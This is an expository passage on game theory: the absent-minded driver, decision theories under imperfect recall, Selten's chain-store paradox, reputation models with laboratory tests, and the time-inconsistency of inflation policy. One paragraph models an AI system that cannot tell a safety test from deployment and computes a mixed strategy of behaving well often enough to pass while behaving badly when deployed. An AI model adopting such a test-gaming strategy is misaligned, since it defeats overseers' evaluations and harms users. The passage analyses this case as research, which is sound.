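Itzhak Gilboa went further and treated the driver as two separate people. Each is equally likely to act first, neither acts twice, and each takes the other's behaviour as given. The only symmetric equilibrium is for both to continue with probability 2/3. The game also has an asymmetric equilibrium, in which one person always exits and the other always continues. The driver then gets home whenever the one who continues acts first, which happens half the time, so the average payoff is 2. No strategy in the original problem can achieve this. Piccione and Rubinstein doubted that anyone at an intersection would think of themselves as one of two such people.

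Gilboa held that one should always formulate decision problems so that no path meets the same information set twice. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) calls this condition the "Heraclitus property" and studies a formal framework in which it holds automatically. The paper adds that the driver's story is not contradictory in itself.

Halpern kept the driver as one person but assumed that any replanning happens at the first intersection. Then α is 1, and the reset formula confirms p = 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein could make sense of this only if the driver takes a desire to change the plan as a sign that this is the first intersection. They then asked why a driver who is content with the plan should rule out being at the second. In *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, Halpern and Pass later defined an equilibrium in which players commit to their strategies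 before the game, which avoids the question of what a driver on the road should do.

Battigalli (1997) allowed a person who reconsiders a plan to change the present act and any later acts at information sets the plan would never have reached. The reasoning is that the person cannot tell the agents who carry out the original plan that it has changed. Piccione and Rubinstein objected that people can often pass on an order without the information behind it. For example, an officer who cannot describe the enemy's position to the artillery may still be able to signal when to fire.

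Piccione and Rubinstein answered their critics in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997). Aumann and colleagues considered it mysterious that a driver at one intersection could control the decision at another. Piccione and Rubinstein found it just as mysterious that a driver could change their present action without treating the change as evidence about what they will do later in identical circumstances.

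They also described a case in which the driver does control the future. A program computes the rational probability of continuing at each intersection. The driver can type Y to accept the result or N to replace the program with one that continues with a different fixed probability from then on. Suppose the program outputs 2/3 and the replacement uses 1/3. A driver who believes that they would have typed Y earlier has α = 0.6, and expects 1.8 from N and 1.6 from Y. The driver would accept only the time-consistent output over every possible replacement.

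The calculation assumes that typing N now is no evidence of what the driver typed before. If the driver instead gives the same answer every time, a driver who types N sees the question only at the first intersection, because the replacement program does not ask it. Y then yields 4/3 and N yields 1, so the driver should type Y. The example therefore shows a conflict only for a driver who takes their past choices as given while controlling their future ones.

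### Matching beliefs to a decision theory

The two ways of thinking about the other intersection correspond to two general theories. Causal decision theory judges an act by what it causes, so the driver takes the act at the other intersection as fixed. Evidential decision theory judges an act by what is likely given that one does it, so a driver who chooses a probability now should expect to have chosen the same one earlier and to choose it again later. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, combine each theory with one of the belief rules. They call consistency "generalized thirding" and Z-consistency "generalized double halving". The driver's problem has the following solutions, with the probability of continuing first and its ex ante value second:

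| | Consistent beliefs (thirding) | Z-consistent beliefs (halving) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal | 0.67, worth 1.33 | 0.74, worth 1.32 |
| Evidential | 0.53, worth 1.28 | 0.67, worth 1.33 |

Aumann and colleagues' solution combines causal theory with thirding. Thirding counts a trip once for every decision made on it, and causal theory credits each decision only with its own effect, so no effect is counted twice. Evidential theory credits each decision with the effect of the whole policy, so each trip should count only once, as it does under halving. Every trip in this problem reaches an intersection, so the evidential halver maximises exactly V(p). Evidential theory with thirding overcounts the policy's effects, while causal theory with halving undercounts them.

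The argument about bets therefore works only against halvers who follow causal decision theory. An evidential halver knows that accepting the bet once means accepting it at every visit. They calculate an expected value of 1/2 × 1.10 − 1/2 × 2 = −0.45 and refuse.

A driver who follows updateless decision theory needs no belief rule here, because the driver does what the best plan prescribed. LessWrong's wiki entry *absent minded driver dilemma* notes that the driver's two decisions are correlated only because of imperfect memory, not because anyone predicts them, as in Newcomb's problem.

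Tewolde and colleagues credit Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer with showing that every ex ante optimal strategy is an equilibrium for an evidential halver, and that every equilibrium for an evidential halver is also one for a causal thirder. Neither converse holds.

A simplified version of one of their examples shows how a causal thirder can get stuck. Someone earns 5 by pressing a left button and then a right one, but after pressing the left button they cannot remember doing it. They can also walk away, and every other sequence of acts earns 0. If the plan is to walk away, pressing left just once gains nothing, because the person will walk away at the next decision, and neither does pressing right first. The plan passes the modified test although it earns 0, while pressing each button with probability 1/2 earns 5/4. If the person shifts a small probability ε from walking away to the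 buttons, in equal parts, the gain is only 5ε²/4, which the test misses because it counts only gains proportional to ε.

An evidential halver would notice the gain, because both presses belong to the same information set. But evidential halvers can still get stuck if they need to change their choices at different information sets, as when Ruth and Sam both choose left. The modified test has an advantage in games with several players, because Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) prove in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* that every finite game has strategies that pass it. Ruth, Sam and their opponent had no equilibrium in separate draws when the two partners counted as one player, but they pass the modified test if all three toss fair coins.

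### How hard the best plan is to find

V(p) is a polynomial, as is the ex ante payoff in any decision problem with imperfect recall. Conversely, any polynomial in a set of probabilities is the payoff of some such problem, so finding the best plan is as hard as maximising polynomials in general. With perfect recall, a computer can find the best plan in time that grows only as a power of the tree's size. Tewolde and colleagues show that without perfect recall the problem is NP-hard, which means that an efficient method would also solve a large class of problems widely thought intractable. This holds even for trees with a single information set and at most three moves on any path.

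Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) note in *Simplifying imperfect recall games* that problems without absentmindedness are NP-hard too, but they find a new class that can be solved efficiently after reordering the moves. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) excludes absentmindedness by assuming that players always know how many moves have been made.

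The strategies that pass the modified test are easier to find. Tewolde and colleagues prove that they are exactly the points that meet the standard slope conditions for a maximum (the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions). A computer can therefore look for one by repeatedly adjusting the strategy to raise the expected payoff. Finding even an approximate one can still be hard in the worst case, though probably not NP-hard. Deciding whether any of them reaches a given payoff is NP-hard.

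Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, tested eight algorithms on 61 problems with up to millions of decision points. Gurobi, a commercial program that always finds the best plan if it finishes, finished on only 28% of them. Ordinary gradient descent reached an approximate slope solution on 72%, and a version of regret matching, a method used in poker programs, did so on 90%. On the listed problems that Gurobi solved, the uphill methods also found the best plan. But the researchers constructed another problem on which all the uphill methods stop at a plan arbitrarily worse than the best one.

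Some of these test problems concern AI systems that cannot tell a safety test from real use. Suppose developers test a system once and deploy it only if it behaves well. The system gets 0 if it fails the test. If deployed, it gets 10 for behaving badly and 1 for behaving well. This is the driver's problem with 10 in place of 4. If g is the probability of behaving well, the expected payoff is g² + 10g(1 − g), which is highest at g = 5/9. The system therefore fails the test 4 times in 9. The test also makes it behave well more than half the time, whereas without a test it would always behave badly.

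Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, measure how much a player would gain from perfect memory. A driver who could remember the first intersection would get 4, three times the payoff of the best plan without memory. In general the gain has no upper limit, but they derive bounds that depend on how many times in a row a player can enter the same information set and on the role of chance.

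Piccione and Rubinstein thought that only a model explaining an economic phenomenon could prove that imperfect recall matters for economics. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) may be such a model. In it, a proposer makes offers over several rounds to a respondent who cannot tell which round it is. With perfect recall, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is immediate agreement on the proposer's preferred terms. With absentmindedness, this is still an equilibrium, but there is another in which agreement may come late and the respondent has some bargaining power.

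### The driver in the laboratory

*Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies* (Levati, Uhl and Zultan, 2013) tested whether people exit more often on the road than they planned. An earlier experiment by Cary Deck and Sudipta Sarangi had found a difference, but its participants could randomise only on the road. In the new experiment, 144 students in Jena chose how many of the 100 balls in an imaginary urn were marked "exit" rather than "continue", and a computer drew a ball at each intersection.

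In the planning stage, each student chose one urn for each of 56 maps, and that urn applied at both intersections. The maps combined 14 sets of payoffs with four background colours, and ten of the sets had the structure of the driver's problem. In the action stage, each map appeared twice among 144 decisions, so that students would lose track of which they had already seen. For half of the students, the first appearance counted as the first intersection. For the other half, the computer decided the order at random, so remembering a map could not help them. Students always made both choices, but the second affected their payoff only if they had continued at the first. The reset argument implies that they should continue less often in the action stage than they had planned, while Aumann and colleagues' argument implies that they have no reason to change.

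They continued less often for all ten sets of payoffs in all four versions of the experiment, and 35 of the 40 differences were significant at the 5% level. On average, the probability of continuing fell to 69% of the planned level when students had to rely on memory, and to 85% when the order was random. One set was the driver's payoffs multiplied by ten, with an optimal probability of 67%:

| Version | Planned | On the road |
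| --- | --- | --- |
| Relying on memory, asked to guess their position | 78% | 44% |
| Relying on memory, not asked | 77% | 53% |
| Random order, asked to guess their position | 74% | 69% |
| Random order, not asked | 80% | 76% |

The gap was real, but the reset argument may not have caused it. Many students seem to have guessed which intersection they were at and then acted as if they knew. Levati and colleagues estimate that the students truly recognised a map only 2–3% of the time, so memory alone cannot explain the gap. But with the driver's payoffs, students who guessed that they were at the second intersection continued 32% of the time, compared with 84% for those who guessed the first. Even when the order was random and a guess was no better than a coin toss, the rates were 59% and 75%.

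The results for another set of payoffs support this. Students got 50 for exiting at the first intersection, 10 for exiting at the second and 30 for passing both, so the best strategy was always to exit. In the planning stage, they continued with an average probability of only 2%, but this rose to 23% on the road. Someone who believes they are at the second intersection would prefer to continue, for 30 instead of 10. However, the planning stage always came first, so practice or fatigue may also have contributed to the differences.

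## A chain store facing entrants

An ex ante optimal strategy may prescribe a foolish act in a situation that never arises, and a player can use this to threaten an opponent. Suppose a chain store has the only shop in a town, and one rival is thinking of opening another. If the rival stays out, the store earns 5 and the rival earns 1 by investing elsewhere. If the rival enters, the store can share the market, and each earns 2, or start a price war, and each earns 0. These payoffs come from Reinhard Selten's *The Chain Store Paradox*, which circulated as a working paper in 1974 and appeared in a journal in 1978.

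### A threat the store would not carry out

The game has two kinds of Nash equilibrium. In one, the rival enters and the store shares. In the other, the store plans to fight and the rival stays out. The rival then gets 1 by staying out and would get 0 by entering, while the store cannot gain by changing its plan, because it already earns 5 and never has to carry the plan out. The threat can deter the rival even if it is uncertain. If the rival thinks a fight has probability x, its expected payoff from entering is 2(1 − x), so it stays out whenever x is above 1/2.

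If the rival did enter, however, the store would earn 2 by sharing and 0 by fighting. The second equilibrium therefore relies on a threat the store would not want to carry out. Game theorists call such a threat "not credible."

Selten's concept of subgame perfection excludes equilibria of this kind. A subgame is a part of the tree that starts at a single decision point, contains everything that can follow, and does not split any information set. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the players' strategies also form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. After the rival enters, the subgame consists only of the store's choice, and the store must share, so the rival enters. Selten introduced the concept in a 1965 article about competition among a few sellers. Econlib quotes his later remark that he had not suspected people would cite the article almost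 exclusively for this definition.

### Removing one's own options

The store would earn 3 more if the rival believed the threat. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, argued that people in this position can gain by giving up some of their freedom. In one example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Saying "$16,000 is my limit" is unlikely to persuade a seller who knows the buyer would pay more. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person and will lose $5,000 by paying more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost the buyer more than $20,000 in total, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

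The chain store could sign a similar contract, promising to pay an outsider 3 if it ever shares the market. Sharing would then bring 2 − 3 = −1, so the store would rather fight. A rival who knows about the contract stays out, and the store earns 5 without paying anything. The penalty has to be above 2, because with a penalty of 1, for example, the store would still share and pay it.

Schelling noticed a weakness in such contracts. If the rival enters anyway and the store fights, the store and the outsider both get nothing, so they would both gain if the outsider released the store for a fee of 1. A rival who foresees this will enter. Schelling suggested making bets with so many people that it would cost too much to bring them all into the negotiation.

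Schelling defines a threat as a declaration that one will do something one would clearly prefer not to do if the occasion arose. A store that would profit from a price war is only giving a warning when it announces one. A threat's success depends on the rival believing that the store has left itself no choice, regardless of whether carrying out the threat would hurt the store more than the rival.

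Schelling described commitments as moves that change the game, and game theorists have made this a rule. As Sandholm explains, noncooperative game theory assumes that players act independently, each in their own interest, and binding agreements belong to another branch of the subject. If a player can make a binding promise, the tree must include making it as a move. The store therefore first decides whether to sign a binding promise to fight. If it signs, it will fight and the rival will stay out. If it does not, it will share and the rival will enter. By backward induction, the store signs. Any claim that the store is determined to fight must be backed by the tree, either in the store's payoffs or in an earlier move.

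### Twenty towns

Selten's store has a branch in each of 20 towns, and each town has one potential rival. The rivals decide one after another, and everyone sees what happened in the earlier towns. The store wants the largest total payoff. A price war in the first town might frighten the other 19 rivals, which seems to give the store a reason to fight that it lacked when there was only one town.

Backward induction implies instead that every rival enters. In the last town, the store has no later rivals to deter, so it will share the market, and the last rival will enter whatever happened before. A price war in town 19 therefore could not influence the last rival, so the store shares there too, and rival 19 enters. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to town 1. The store earns 20 × 2 = 40, although it would earn 100 if every rival stayed out. The argument also holds for 2,000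 towns.

Selten accepted the logic but did not believe that people would, or should, behave this way. Selten would have fought the early entrants as the store, and had met nobody who planned to follow the induction argument. A price war earns the store 2 less than sharing the market, and each rival it keeps away earns it 3 more than sharing. In *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, Trockel (1986) imagines a store that fights in the first seven towns and so keeps the next nine rivals out. Those nine towns earn it 45, more than the 40 it would get by sharing in all twenty. Selten concluded that a theory of limited rationality was needed, in which people can understand an argument without acting on it.

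The induction argument also implies that rivals should ignore evidence. The theory assumes that the store is rational and that everyone knows it. A rival who has seen the store fight ten times in a row must therefore still expect it to share the next market, even though the theory predicted that none of those fights would happen.

Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, proposed that players should treat one another's future moves as uncertain, just as they treat moves by chance. Suppose you can either take a sure sum of money or let an anonymous stranger decide whether you both get nothing or you get $1 million and the stranger gets $1. Most of the people Rosenthal asked would have taken a sure sum below $1 million, even though a stranger who prefers $1 to nothing would choose the outcome that gives them the million. In the chain-store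 game, if players are more likely to make mistakes that lose them less money, small doubts about the last town make the store's choice in the previous town less certain, and this uncertainty can grow as one reasons back to earlier towns. Most rivals may then stay out. The weakness of this approach is that the theorist has to supply the probabilities.

Trockel kept everyone rational and changed the order of moves instead. In this version, the store chooses between fighting and sharing in each town without knowing whether the rival has entered. Trockel argued that this is the same decision as in the original game, because the choice matters only if the rival enters. A store that is sure the rival will stay out then loses nothing by planning to fight, so deterrence can be part of a sequential equilibrium. But in a single town, any chance of entry would make sharing the better plan, so this equilibrium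 fails Selten's trembling-hand test.

### A small chance that the store likes to fight

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) changes Selten's game by making the rivals unsure of the store's payoffs. With a small probability the store is "strong", meaning that it prefers a price war to sharing the market. Otherwise it is "weak" and has Selten's payoffs. The store knows which it is, but the rivals can only judge from its behaviour.

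Let p be the probability that the next rival assigns to the store's being strong. This probability changes in three ways:

- If a rival stays out, nobody learns anything and p stays the same.
- If the store shares, p falls to zero, because a strong store would have fought. Every later rival then enters.
- If the store fights, Bayes' rule gives a new value of p / (p + (1 − p)f), where f is the probability that a weak store would have fought.

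We find f by working backwards from the last town. A weak store shares there, so the last rival prefers to stay out only if p is above 1/2. Suppose p is below 1/2 in the second-last town. If a weak store always fought there, a fight would reveal nothing, the last rival would still enter, and the store would have fought for no benefit. If a weak store never fought there, a fight would prove that the store was strong and keep the last rival away, so a weak store would want to fight. In equilibrium a weak store therefore randomises, fighting just often enough that a fight raises p to exactly 1/2 and leaves the last rival indifferent.

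By Bayes' rule, a fight can raise p to 1/2 only if its total probability, counting both kinds of store, is p ÷ 1/2 = 2p. The second-last rival stays out if this is above 1/2, which means that p is above 1/4. Repeating the argument halves the threshold at each step. With n towns left, counting the rival's own, the rival stays out if

p > (1/2)ⁿ.

The base is 1/2 because Selten's rivals stay out when they think a fight is more likely than not. Other payoffs give a different base between 0 and 1, but the threshold always shrinks in the same way.

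Suppose the rivals start with p = 0.01. With seven towns left, the threshold is (1/2)⁷, or about 0.008, so the rivals in the first 14 towns stay out. With six towns left, the threshold is about 0.016, so the rival in town 15 enters. The store fights with probability 0.01 ÷ (1/2)⁵ = 0.32, so entering is worth 0.68 × 2 = 1.36, more than the 1 from staying out. If the store shares, all the later rivals enter. If it fights, p rises to 1/32, the threshold in town 16, and the rival there stays out with probability 2/3. A weak store is therefore willing to randomise in town 15, because it loses 2 by fighting and gains an expected 2/3 × 3 = 2.

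A weak store expects 14 × 5 = 70 from the quiet towns and 12 from the last six, for a total of 82. The following table applies the same calculation to other starting probabilities:

| Chance that the store is strong | Towns before the first entry | Weak store's expected total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11 | 73 |
| 1 in 100 | 14 | 82 |
| 1 in 10 | 17 | 91 |
| Binding commitment to fight | 20 | 100 |

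The threat in the early towns is now credible. If the first rival entered by mistake, a weak store that shared the market would earn 2 in that town and then 38 from the others. If it fought, it would earn nothing in that town but expect 77 from the others. The store would want to carry out its plan at every point, so it does not need to bind itself.

A weak store fights the first entrant only if it cares enough about the future. Kreps and Wilson show that it shares instead if each town's payoff counts for less than a certain fraction of the previous town's. With Selten's payoffs, that fraction is 0.4.

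The result also depends on how rivals interpret unexpected behaviour. Suppose there are two towns and the store is strong with probability 2/3. In one sequential equilibrium, the first rival enters and even a strong store shares the market, because the second rival would take a fight as a sign of weakness. Kreps and Wilson considered such beliefs implausible. If fighting never leaves p lower than sharing would have, play must follow the pattern described above, except when p starts exactly at one of the thresholds.

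A rival may have a reputation to protect too. Kreps and Wilson also study a single rival who can enter repeatedly and who may be strong, meaning it prefers to enter even when the store fights. A weak rival then has a reason to keep entering, and a weak store has a reason to keep fighting, until one of them gives in. In a version with continuous time and Selten's payoffs, suppose the store is strong with probability 0.01. If the rival is also strong with probability 0.01, a weak store expects about 78% of what it would gain by keeping the rival out throughout. If the probability that the rival is strong is above about 0.046, a weak store expects to gain nothing.

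### Other kinds of doubt

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached similar conclusions by giving the rivals a different kind of doubt. In their model, a price war always costs the store money in the town where it happens. The rivals allow for a tiny chance that the store follows a fixed rule of fighting every entrant, perhaps because it has bound itself to the rule or because its managers do not calculate as game theorists do. They also allow for a chance that the store always shares the market, but the only effect of this is to encourage some rivals to test the store early.

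Stores in this model differ in how much a price war costs them, and rivals differ in what they could earn elsewhere. A store fights if its cost is below a cutoff, which is higher when more towns remain. Rivals who see a store fight therefore learn that its cost is below the cutoff or that it follows the fixed rule. Milgrom and Roberts find that a reputation is worth more if its owner can use it more often or with less delay.

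They also calculate the maximum number of rivals that could enter against a store that always fights. Suppose every rival can earn at least 75% as much elsewhere as by entering without a fight. If the odds that the store follows the fixed rule are about one in a thousand, no more than four rivals enter, however many towns there are. The limit rises only to nine for odds of one in a million and 14 for one in a billion.

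The store can still deter rivals even if they all know that it would rather share the market. Milgrom and Roberts give an example with two rivals and three equally likely states. In state A the store always fights, and in states B and C it is an ordinary store. The first rival knows the state. The second cannot tell A from B, and the store cannot tell B from C. An ordinary store loses 0.2 by fighting and gains 1 by keeping a rival out. A rival gets 0.8 if it stays out, 1 if it enters and the store shares the market, and 0 if it enters and the store fights.

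If the store fights the first rival in state B, the second rival still thinks A and B are equally likely and stays out, since entering is worth only 0.5. In state C, the second rival enters even if the store fights. An ordinary store therefore expects 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.3 from fighting and nothing from sharing, so it would fight, and the first rival stays out. This happens even in state C, where both rivals know the store is ordinary. Selten's argument requires this fact to be common knowledge, which it is not here because the store does not know whether the second rival knows it.

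Milgrom and Roberts wanted to answer economists who held that predatory pricing (cutting prices to drive out a rival) is irrational because it costs more than it brings in. Their examples include shipping companies that ran "fighting ships" against new competitors, and the price wars that followed when Procter & Gamble began selling Folger's coffee in the eastern United States. They concede that it is hard to tell whether the firms cut prices to deter others. A successful reputation also leaves little evidence because rivals who believe it stay away, as in the example with 20 towns, where no price war happens in the first 14.

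A more serious difficulty is that the theorist chooses which doubt to put in the model. Kreps and Wilson suspected that the right small uncertainty could produce almost any behaviour in a long game, and admitted that game theory gives no help in choosing it. The choice seems reasonable for price wars, since it is easy to imagine a firm that always fights. The models show that Selten's conclusion is fragile, but they do not establish that people reason in this way.

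### Patient stores and fading reputations

If the store operates in infinitely many towns, its threat to fight can be credible even when entrants are certain of its type. Milgrom and Roberts show that this game has infinitely many equilibria, ranging from the store deterring every entrant to sharing the market with all of them. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved in 1989 that a small chance that the store is committed to fighting rules out the equilibria that are bad for a patient store.

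To see why, suppose again that the store always fights with probability 0.01, and that a weak store imitates this behaviour. A rival enters only if they think the probability of a fight is at most 1/2. When the fight comes, p must at least double. After six fights it is at least 0.64, and nobody enters again. In the worst case the six fights come first. If each town's payoff counts for δ times the previous one's, the store's average payoff is then at least

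δ⁶ × 5.

This is 4.71 for δ = 0.99 and 2.66 for δ = 0.9. A weak store can always choose this strategy, so it earns at least this much in every equilibrium. As δ approaches 1, the bound approaches 5, the payoff from a binding commitment.

The argument works because the store wants rivals to stay out, even though rivals who do so learn nothing about how it would respond to entry. It can fail if the party trying to build a reputation is harmed when others stay away. For example, a borrower who would repay every loan cannot show this to lenders who never lend.

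It also matters that everyone sees exactly what the store did. In *Imperfect monitoring and impermanent reputations*, Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson (2004) study cases where others see only unreliable signs of it. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, people eventually learn what type they are dealing with, and the false reputation disappears. Suppose diners cannot watch a restaurant's kitchen and know only whether they enjoyed their meals. If they were almost certain that the cooks always take care, they would blame a bad meal on chance, and the owner could save effort with little harm to the restaurant's reputation. An ordinary restaurant therefore cannot keep behaving exactly like one that always takes care, and once its behaviour differs, diners can tell the two apart from a long enough record of meals.

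This is consistent with Fudenberg and Levine, because a patient owner may earn nearly the commitment payoff for a long time before the reputation fades. *Impermanent Types and Permanent Reputations* shows that a reputation can last if the owner may occasionally be replaced without the diners' knowledge. Old evidence then becomes less relevant, so the diners never become certain of the current owner's type.

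### Reputation in the laboratory

Colin Camerer and Keith Weigelt published an early test of these models in 1988. In their game, one borrower met eight lenders in turn. A lender earned 10 by refusing to lend, earned 40 if the borrower repaid a loan and lost 100 if the borrower kept the money. An ordinary borrower earned 60 by repaying, 150 by keeping the money and 10 without a loan. With probability 1/3, the borrower instead had payoffs that made repaying the better choice.

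A lender should lend if the probability of repayment is above 11/14 (about 0.79), so 11/14 replaces 1/2 in the threshold formula. The starting probability of 0.33 lies between (11/14)⁵ (about 0.30) and (11/14)⁴ (about 0.38). In theory, then, the first four lenders will lend, and refusals may start with the fifth. With practice, participants came fairly close to this pattern. Ordinary borrowers usually repaid early loans and were much more likely to keep the money near the end.

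Lenders trusted borrowers somewhat more than the theory implied. Camerer and Weigelt could explain this by assuming that lenders expected about 17% of ordinary borrowers to behave like the reliable ones. They called this belief a "homemade prior" because participants brought it with them to the experiment. It raises the starting probability that a borrower will act reliably to about 0.44 and delays the first refusals by one lender. The idea is plausible, but Camerer and Weigelt estimated the 17% from the behaviour it was supposed to explain. When John Neral and Jack Ochs repeated the experiment in 1992 and then changed a payoff, behaviour did not shift as the theory predicts.

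Yun Joo Jung, John Kagel and Dan Levin tested the chain-store game itself in 1994, with eight potential entrants. An entrant earned 95 by staying out, 150 if the store shared the market and 80 if it fought. A weak store earned 300 without entry, 160 by sharing and 70 by fighting, and one store in three was strong. These payoffs again give a base of 11/14, so the first four potential entrants should stay out and the fifth should enter. Weak stores commonly fought early entrants and became more willing to share as the end approached. An experiment by Mark Isaac and Vernon Smith in 1985 had found no predatory pricing, but its firms did not face a series of later entrants they could deter.

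These results support the idea that people fight or repay for the sake of their reputation, and that they do so less as the end approaches. They give less support to the exact equilibrium. According to the theory, for instance, rivals should have stayed out of the first four markets, but some entered and were met with price wars.

### How far reputation replaces commitment

In the example with 20 towns, the store earns 40 by sharing everywhere, and commitment would add 60. A reputation based on a 1-in-100 doubt adds 42, or 70% as much, without a binding contract. But the same doubt adds nothing for a store with six towns or fewer, whereas a contract works even in a single town. Reputation is therefore a good substitute for commitment when a large firm has many similar markets or a central bank sets policy year after year, but a poor one when somebody needs to be believed only once, like Schelling's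 house buyer.

The store also cannot choose its reputation as freely as it could choose the terms of a contract. Fighting deters rivals because they think the store might prefer to fight. To commit itself to a complicated rule, such as fighting only in towns where the rival has borrowed heavily, the store would need rivals to think it might follow exactly that rule.

Contracts may in turn depend on reputation. The store's contract fails if the outsider will release the store for a fee. Schelling imagined firms that specialise in holding such contracts. These firms could stay in business only as long as people believed they never renegotiated.

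## A government that promises low inflation

A government that promises low inflation has to keep its promise every year, unlike a chain store, which never has to carry out a threat that succeeds. Each year the government could lower unemployment for a while by letting prices rise faster than people expected. Kydland and Prescott argued in 1977 that a government with this freedom will end up with higher inflation and no less unemployment, even if it is competent and far-sighted and wants only what its citizens want. The argument helped win them the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics.

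### What choosing afresh leaves out

Kydland and Prescott set out to apply optimal control theory to economic policy. The theory is a method for steering a system, such as a rocket, by choosing the best setting at each moment given the system's current state. They noticed that the resulting policies were not the best possible, but considered this a minor problem until criticism from the economist Christopher Sims made them reconsider. The method works if the system's state depends only on past and present settings, but the state of an economy also depends on the settings people expect in the future.

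Their simplest case has two periods. The government chooses a policy g₁ in the first period and g₂ in the second, and the public makes the decisions x₁ and x₂. Everyone agrees on a measure of social welfare, S(x₁, x₂, g₁, g₂). People look ahead, so their first decision depends on both policies:

x₁ = X₁(g₁, g₂) and x₂ = X₂(x₁, g₁, g₂).

When the second period arrives, x₁ is in the past. The government therefore considers only the direct effect of g₂ on welfare and its effect through x₂. At the best choice, a small change in g₂ no longer helps:

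∂S/∂g₂ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂X₂/∂g₂ = 0.

This is the consistent policy. A government that could choose g₂ in advance and bind itself would also take account of the effect on x₁. Its condition is

∂S/∂g₂ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂X₂/∂g₂ + ∂X₁/∂g₂ × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂X₂/∂x₁) = 0.

The added term is the effect of the later policy on the public's first decision, multiplied by the effect of that decision on welfare. Under discretion, the government ignores this term. The consistent policy is optimal only if the term is zero, either because the later policy does not affect the public's first decision or because a small change in that decision does not affect welfare.

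One of Kydland and Prescott's examples concerns houses on a flood plain. Suppose some families would gain 3 from living there if they were safe. Floods would cost them 8, and dams to prevent the floods would cost taxpayers 5. The plain should stay empty, because the dams cost more than the families would gain. If the families knew the government would never build dams, they would stay away, since they would lose 5 by moving there. But once the houses exist, spending 5 on dams prevents damage of 8, so a government that cares about total welfare builds them. The families foresee this and move in, and society loses 2. Here x₁ is the decision to settle and g₂ is the decision to build dams. A law against building on the plain would solve the problem.

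Patents raise the same issue. Once someone has invented a drug, the most efficient policy is to let every manufacturer copy it, but inventors who expect this have little reason to invent anything. Kydland and Prescott point out that few people would seriously propose cancelling patents on efficiency grounds. Economists ask how long a patent should last, weighing the incentive to invent against the cost of a monopoly. Kydland and Prescott thought the standard advice on inflation and unemployment was as absurd as cancelling patents.

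### Planning when people make forecasts

A walker deciding whether to take a waterproof plays what economists call a game against nature, because the weather does not depend on the walker's plans. Kydland and Prescott describe economic planning as "a game against rational economic agents", whose decisions depend on what they expect the government to do. Kydland and Prescott assume rational expectations, which means that people make the best forecasts they can with the information they have, including what they know about how the economy works and how the government chooses policy. Their forecasts can be wrong, but not in a way they could have predicted.

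Economists had often assumed instead that people forecast inflation mechanically from past prices. If they did, electing a government that cared more about unemployment would not affect expected inflation until prices started to rise faster. Kydland and Prescott thought the election would affect expectations at once. They acknowledged that economists still disagreed about whether people's actual forecasts are rational, but their case against optimal control requires only that people can partly predict how policy will respond to events.

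The government and the public have the same goals, so the word "against" is a little misleading. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) illustrates this with a government that must raise a fixed sum by taxing income from labour and capital, and wants to do so in the way best for its citizens. Before people save, it wants a moderate tax on capital so that they are not discouraged from saving. Once they have saved, the tax can no longer discourage that saving, so the government takes all the income from capital to keep taxes on labour low. People who foresee this save nothing, and the whole sum has to come from taxes on labour.

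The argument also applies to well-informed policymakers. Milton Friedman had argued for fixed rules because policymakers know too little about how strongly and how soon their actions take effect. Fischer (1988) explains in *Rules Versus Discretion in Monetary Policy* that there was an easy reply, which is that policymakers with discretion can follow a good rule and still change course when necessary. Kydland and Prescott answer that the freedom to change course affects what people expect.

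The policymakers consider how their decisions affect the whole future, so they are not short-sighted. But nothing makes later policymakers consider how their choices affect what people do today. Unlike Strotz's consumer, the government has the same preferences throughout, and its inconsistency comes from the constraints it faces.

Policymakers can also arrive at the consistent policy by trial and error. Kydland and Prescott simulated an economy in which the government varies an investment tax credit. The government estimates how firms invest, chooses the best credit assuming that firms will keep behaving that way, and estimates again after they adjust. In one simulation, the economy did better for two rounds but then declined, and it ended up worse off than if the government had never used the credit. In another, the economy fluctuated more with every round.

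### Inflation without lower unemployment

In the inflation model, employers and workers agree on wages before they know how fast prices will rise. If prices rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper relative to the goods it produces, and firms hire more people. Unemployment is

u = u* − α(π − πᵉ),

where π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation that people expected. The natural rate u* is the level of unemployment when inflation is as expected, and α measures how strongly unemployment responds to a surprise.

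The government would like unemployment to be below the natural rate. *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model* (Barro and Gordon, 1981) suggests that the public wants this too, because taxes and unemployment benefits lead people to work less than would be best for society. In the paper's model, the government's loss increases with the square of inflation and the square of the gap between unemployment and its target.

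For example, suppose that the natural rate is 6%, the target is 4%, and each percentage point of surprise inflation lowers unemployment by one point. If the government gives the two goals equal weight, its loss is

L = ½π² + ½(π − πᵉ − 2)².

The second term is zero when surprise inflation is 2, because unemployment is then at its target of 4%.

If the government can bind itself to an inflation rate, people expect that rate and it surprises nobody. Inflation then has a cost but no benefit, so the best choice is zero, with a loss of 2. A government with discretion takes πᵉ as given, since people have already formed their expectations. The loss is smallest when

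π + (π − πᵉ − 2) = 0, or π = 1 + πᵉ/2.

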